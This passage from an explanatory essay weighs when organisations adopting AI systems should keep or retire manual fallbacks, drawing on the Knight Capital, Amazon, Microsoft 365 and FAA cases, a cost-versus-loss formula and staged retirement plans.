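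Such a test would have to be large. If an agent catches 45 of 50 removals, its true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from 78 to 97 percent. Researchers would need about 600 harmless requests with no false alarms to show with 95 percent confidence that the agent flags fewer than 0.5 percent of such requests. The company in the example has only 10 removals a year, so collecting 50 real ones would take five years, and the researchers would have to construct most of the cases.

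The researchers would also need a trustworthy answer key. If another model decides which requests remove a fallback by reading the same records as the agent, it may repeat the agent's mistakes and mark them as correct. For at least some cases, they should make the change in a copy of the company's systems, switch off the AI system, and time how long it takes real staff to release a payment.

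## When retiring a fallback is justified

Some fallbacks are worth retiring because the expense and risk of keeping them outweigh the protection they provide. A company that keeps every fallback continues paying for old ledgers and idle queues even as the people who understand them leave. Old logins can give intruders a way in, and staff in an outage might follow instructions that no longer match the software. Managers might also take risks because they believe an outdated fallback still works.

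### Knight Capital's unused code

Old software can also do damage by starting unintentionally. Knight Capital, a broker that handled about a tenth of trading in US-listed shares, lost more than $460 million in August 2012 because of code it had stopped using nine years earlier. The US Securities and Exchange Commission describes the events in *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order that Knight accepted without admitting or denying the findings.

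Knight's trading software split each customer's order into smaller ones and sent them to the market. An old function called Power Peg used a counter to stop once it had filled the order. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left it on the servers. In 2005 it moved the counter to another part of the program and did not test whether Power Peg still worked.

In July 2012 Knight set out to replace Power Peg with new code, and reused the flag that had once switched Power Peg on. A technician copied the new code to seven of the eight servers, and nobody checked the work. When orders carrying the flag reached the eighth server on 1 August, Power Peg started and, without its counter, kept trading. It turned 212 orders into 4 million trades in about 45 minutes. Staff tried to fix the problem by removing the new code from the seven working servers, which activated Power Peg on those as well.

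Knight neither maintained nor removed Power Peg, an old system that could act by itself. Nobody planned to use it if something else failed, so it was not a fallback, but the case still supports retiring such systems. However, the accident happened during a removal, and the SEC thought a simple second check could have caught the missed server. Knight also had no clear guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system from the market. The loss averaged about $10 million a minute, so a manual procedure for stopping the system would have been valuable.

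A runbook can't start by itself in this way, because somebody has to decide to follow it. But software can still trigger some parts of a manual fallback, and those parts carry the same danger. For example, the hospital's AI system might send unreadable prescriptions to the old refills queue, where nobody would see them. An alarm on the queue would help if somebody was responsible for answering it. Knight's systems sent staff 97 emails with the error "Power Peg disabled" before the market opened, and nobody acted on them.

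### Amazon's case against fallbacks in software

In the AWS essay *Avoiding fallback in distributed systems*, Amazon engineer Jacob Gabrielson makes a broader case for removal. He defines a fallback as a different mechanism for achieving the same result and explains why Amazon almost never uses one in its software.

Around 2001, Amazon's website began to show shipping times for every product. The web servers read these from local caches, which held copies of data from a central database. If a cache failed, its server queried the database directly. This worked for months, until all the caches failed at about the same time. Every server then queried the database at once, and the database locked up. The whole website went down, and so did Amazon's warehouses worldwide, which used the same database. Without the fallback, customers would have lost only the shipping times.

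Gabrielson's five objections apply to manual procedures to different degrees.

| Objection | Where it applies to people | Where it does not |
|---|---|---|
| Fallbacks are hard to test | A drill rarely reproduces an outage that affects every department | Staff can practise most steps on a normal day |
| The fallback can fail too | Clerks may lack a login or a current list | They can sometimes find another way to do the work |
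| It can make the outage worse | Staff who phone another department about every case can overload it | They work more slowly than software, and a manager can tell them to stop |
| It is worse than the main system, or it would be the main system | Manual work is slower and may contain more errors | It may be the only option when the AI provider is offline |
| Its faults stay hidden for years | Instructions go out of date and skills fade | Staff who use the procedure often will find many of the faults |

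Gabrielson's essay makes an exception for fallbacks that people carry out. When an airport's display boards fail, staff may have to write flight information on whiteboards, a fallback he calls "necessary" even though whiteboards are hard to read and keep up to date. His evidence on software fallbacks is one outage and Amazon's general experience. He doesn't count the times a fallback worked, which engineers probably remember less well than the failures.

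One of Amazon's remedies is to use both routes all the time. The hospital could send 20 of its 2,000 daily refill requests to the fourteen clerks, or about seven a week each. The clerks would discover a missing login within days, although so few requests would not show whether they could handle 150 urgent ones in a day. Amazon also sends some data to its servers before they need it. The hospital could similarly print a list of pending urgent requests every morning.

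Gabrielson prefers to spend the money on making the main system more reliable. That is harder for the hospital, because it can't fix problems at the company that hosts its AI model.

### Comparing the cost with the loss averted

When the only harm is financial, an organisation can compare what a fallback costs each year with what it saves. Keeping it is worthwhile if

f × w × L > C + R,

where

- f is the number of failures per year that last long enough for people to need the fallback
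- w is the chance that the fallback works when they need it
- L is the loss it prevents in one failure, compared with the next best thing people could do
- C is its yearly cost, including drills
- R is the average yearly loss that it causes, for example through break-ins.

Suppose a furniture retailer uses an AI system to decide how much stock to order, and keeps an old forecasting server in case the system fails. The server costs £32,000 a year and no longer gets security updates. The retailer estimates a 1-in-200 chance each year of a break-in through it that would cost £2 million, which adds £10,000. The AI system has a long failure once in two years. Managers could then repeat last week's order, at a cost of £15,000 more than if they used the old server. The server works 80 percent of the time, so it saves

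0.5 × 0.8 × 15,000 = £6,000 a year,

against a cost of £42,000. The retailer should retire it. The AI system would have to fail 3.5 times a year, seven times as often as expected, before the server paid for itself, so a rough estimate of the failure rate is enough.

The retailer also spends £60,000 a year on having two dispatchers practise planning deliveries by hand, and their mistakes on real deliveries cost another £12,000. If the AI delivery planner failed, they would have a 90 percent chance of preventing £400,000 in refunds and lost sales.

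| The planner fails once in | Average yearly saving | Yearly cost | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 years | £90,000 | £72,000 | Keep |
| 5 years | £72,000 | £72,000 | Either |
| 6 years | £60,000 | £72,000 | Retire |

The retailer is unlikely to know which row applies to it. If the planner's supplier has recorded two such failures in ten years, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from once in 17 months to once in 41 years. A few months without a failure would add almost no information, as the hospital manager's 90-day trial showed.

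When the result is this close, the retailer should give more weight to whether it can reverse the decision. If it keeps the dispatchers for now, it can still retire the fallback next year, but if they leave, it may have to train new ones to restore it. It could also look for a cheaper version. If one dispatcher cost half as much and could prevent £280,000 of the loss, the average saving at one failure in six years would be £42,000, against a cost of £36,000. The reduced fallback would be worth keeping in all three rows.

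When two fallbacks protect the same service, each makes the other seem less valuable, so two managers could each correctly calculate that their own fallback is not worth its cost. After one fallback is retired, somebody has to recalculate L for the other.

If a single failure could bankrupt the company or injure someone, the formula should apply only to protection above a fixed minimum, like the one the FAA set for its radio beacons.

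### Choosing a response

An agent that detects a fallback removal can recommend one of five responses.

| Response | When it is suitable | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Proceed | The fallback costs clearly more than it saves, and the service would still meet any required minimum | Retire the retailer's forecasting server |
| Keep a reduced version | Part of the fallback provides most of the protection | Keep one dispatcher |
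| Require a tested substitute | The service needs a fallback, but a different one would do | Close the refills queue once another clinic has shown that it can process 150 urgent requests a day |
| Delay | Somebody can soon supply a missing fact | Wait for next month's drill |
| Refer to a named person | Another decision relied on the fallback, or people outside the team would bear the harm | Ask the head of the risk committee about the payments queue |

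The FAA chose to keep a smaller network of remote communications outlets, the radio stations pilots use to talk to flight service staff on the ground. *FAA To Decommission 674 Flight Service RCOs* (Ryan, 2026) reports that the agency will close 674 outlets and keep 262, after public comments and further safety reviews.

If a decision to retire a fallback is delayed, the delay needs an end date so that it doesn't become a refusal nobody has to justify. If the decision is referred to someone, the referral needs a deadline and a deputy who can answer in that person's place. If neither answers, the fallback should stay, which gives the team that wants the saving a reason to pursue an answer. This is the opposite of the FCC's rule, which treats silence as approval.

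### When another automated system is good enough

The substitute might be a second AI system. People would still be unable to take over, so the change would still count as removing a manual fallback, but customers may not mind who or what does the work. The second system is adequate if it can start within the longest tolerable outage, sustain the minimum service, and keep running through the failures that stop the first. Staff should also have switched real work to it recently.

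Surviving the same failures is the hardest of these conditions to meet. Let u be the chance that the second system is down for reasons of its own, and c the share of the first system's failures whose cause also stops the second. The chance that the second system is unavailable when the first fails is

c + (1 − c) × u.

Suppose u, the second system's chance of failing for reasons unrelated to the first, is 1 percent. If the systems share no causes of failure, the chance that the second fails when the first does is also 1 percent. If a tenth of the first system's failures have causes that also disable the second, that chance is 10.9 percent. Making the second system ten times more reliable lowers it only to 10.1 percent, so the money is better spent on removing the shared causes.

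Radpour (2026), in *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking*, applies similar reasoning to laboratory safety. If a person spots 80 percent of hazards and an AI system spots 70 percent, the two together miss 0.2 × 0.3 = 6 percent, assuming their errors are independent. Radpour expects the errors to be mostly independent because a language model doesn't get tired, but the figures are projections. The argument favours keeping people alongside AI. A hospital that replaced its clerks with a second AI system would lose the difference between the kinds of mistakes people and AI make.

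According to ITPro's *Microsoft 365 outage* (2026), Microsoft maintained two "independent and heterogeneous" gateway systems to carry traffic to its online office software, so that services could move from one to the other if either failed. On 11 or 12 November 2026, about 15 hours before an outage, its Teams chat service moved to the gateway that also served email. That gateway had a hidden defect from a July update, and nearly 14 percent of its capacity was out of service. At peak traffic, the extra load triggered the defect.

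IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Apologises for Massive Global Outage and Reveals Three Factors* reports that as servers stopped, the system sent their traffic to the remaining ones and overloaded those too. More than 80 percent of the gateway's servers stopped responding in less than two hours, and the disruption lasted almost 24 hours. In Amazon's 2001 outage, a protective measure similarly moved too much work onto something that others needed.

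A second AI provider would not have helped a company whose agents read customers' requests from Microsoft's email, because OpenAI and Anthropic both reported errors in the connectors that link their models to that service. Some British police forces also had trouble with email and online reporting, and the National Police Chiefs' Council told people with urgent concerns to phone.

An agent can find such links by listing what each system needs, including its model, host, network, login service and source of data, and looking for anything that appears in both lists. It should also check whether the same people update both systems. AWS gives each group of data centres separate power and networks, and avoids changing several groups at once. A company with two AI providers could likewise update its instructions for one and wait a week before updating the other.

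### Retiring a fallback in stages

Even a well-supported decision to retire a fallback may be wrong, so the organisation should keep the ability to restore it for as long as it can. It can start by running the old and new systems in parallel on the same work and comparing the results. The parallel run should include the busiest time of the year or month, since the Microsoft defect caused no trouble for more than three months, until the load increased.

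Parallel running has its own risk because it connects equipment that nobody designed to work together. On 13 November 2026 the FAA stopped flights across the United States after a contractor installed a new router in Arkansas. WSVN's *FAA leader explains how faulty technology in Arkansas disrupted air traffic* reports that, according to the FAA, the technician forced the installation through without knowing that the main fibre line had a fault. This flooded a backup copper line with messages, which overwhelmed the older routers and made radar and communications unstable at 17 of 22 regional centres. The contractor blamed an incompatibility between the two types of router. Technicians had already installed the new type at least 68 times without trouble.

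The old routers also allowed the FAA to undo the upgrade. The Korea Times' *FAA halts installation of routers that led to ground stop* (2026) reports that the agency switched off the new routers and ran the network on 25-year-old equipment while it investigated. Senators believed that the contractor had installed only about 400 of more than 3,600 new routers. If the contractor had finished and the old routers had been scrapped, the FAA could not have switched back.

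In the next stage, the old system becomes read-only, so staff can look things up but not enter new work. A read-only system can't send orders to a stock market. This stage would suit the claims office, where adjusters need the old system only to confirm a customer's cover. But the records go out of date unless somebody keeps copying in the changes. If 1 percent of policies change each week, about 10 percent of the records will be wrong after ten weeks without updates.

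Before the final step, staff should hold a drill in which both the automated system and the old one are off. They need a way to end the drill that does not depend on anything they have switched off, as the crew of G-EZJK discovered. They also have to clean up afterwards. According to the SEC, after a weekend disaster-recovery test at Knight in October 2011, one trading desk was still using the test data when the market opened on Monday, and Knight lost nearly $7.5 million.

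The retirement plan should also state the date after which the fallback cannot be restored. Suppose the retailer's dispatchers leave on 31 March, the licence for their planning software ends on 30 June, and the last backup expires on 30 September. The plan should give 31 March, because the software and backups are of little use without the dispatchers. Before that date, a named manager should have to either confirm the retirement after reviewing the drill results or extend the dispatchers' contracts.

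### How the FAA replaced its pilot-notice system

The FAA followed some of these stages when it replaced the system that distributes NOTAMs, the notices pilots receive about closed runways and other temporary conditions. It had good reason to retire the old system. According to AVweb's *FAA Completes First Phase Of NOTAM System Overhaul*, a corrupted database file stopped the old system in January 2023 and led to a nationwide halt in flights. A system that fails like this is also a poor fallback, because w is low.

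The US Department of Transportation planned to run the new service alongside the old one for a few months and complete the replacement in February 2026. The switch happened about two months late.

| Step | Date |
|---|---|
| Planned replacement of the US NOTAM System | February 2026 |
| Scheduled switch to the new service | 18 April 2026, midnight to 4 a.m. |
| Announcement that the first phase was complete | 12 May 2026 |
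| Planned closure of a second old platform, the Federal NOTAM Service | Later in 2026 |

NBAA (2026), an association for business aviation, told its members that notices already active would stay available through the usual channels during the four-hour switch, and that the FAA recommended also using the search page of the Federal NOTAM Service. After 4 a.m., notices on that page would come from the new service, so a failure of the new service would probably have stopped fresh notices from reaching the page. Although the page still looked like a second source and was not due to close until later, it was no longer an independent fallback from that morning on.

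MeriTalk's *FAA Claims Victory in First Phase of NOTAM Overhaul* (2026) reports that the FAA shut down the US NOTAM System and moved thousands of users to the new service more than a year ahead of an earlier forecast of late 2027. Finishing early does not show that the new service is more reliable. The FAA has halted flights nationwide only three times in the past 25 years, so it may take many years to find out whether the new service makes such halts rarer.
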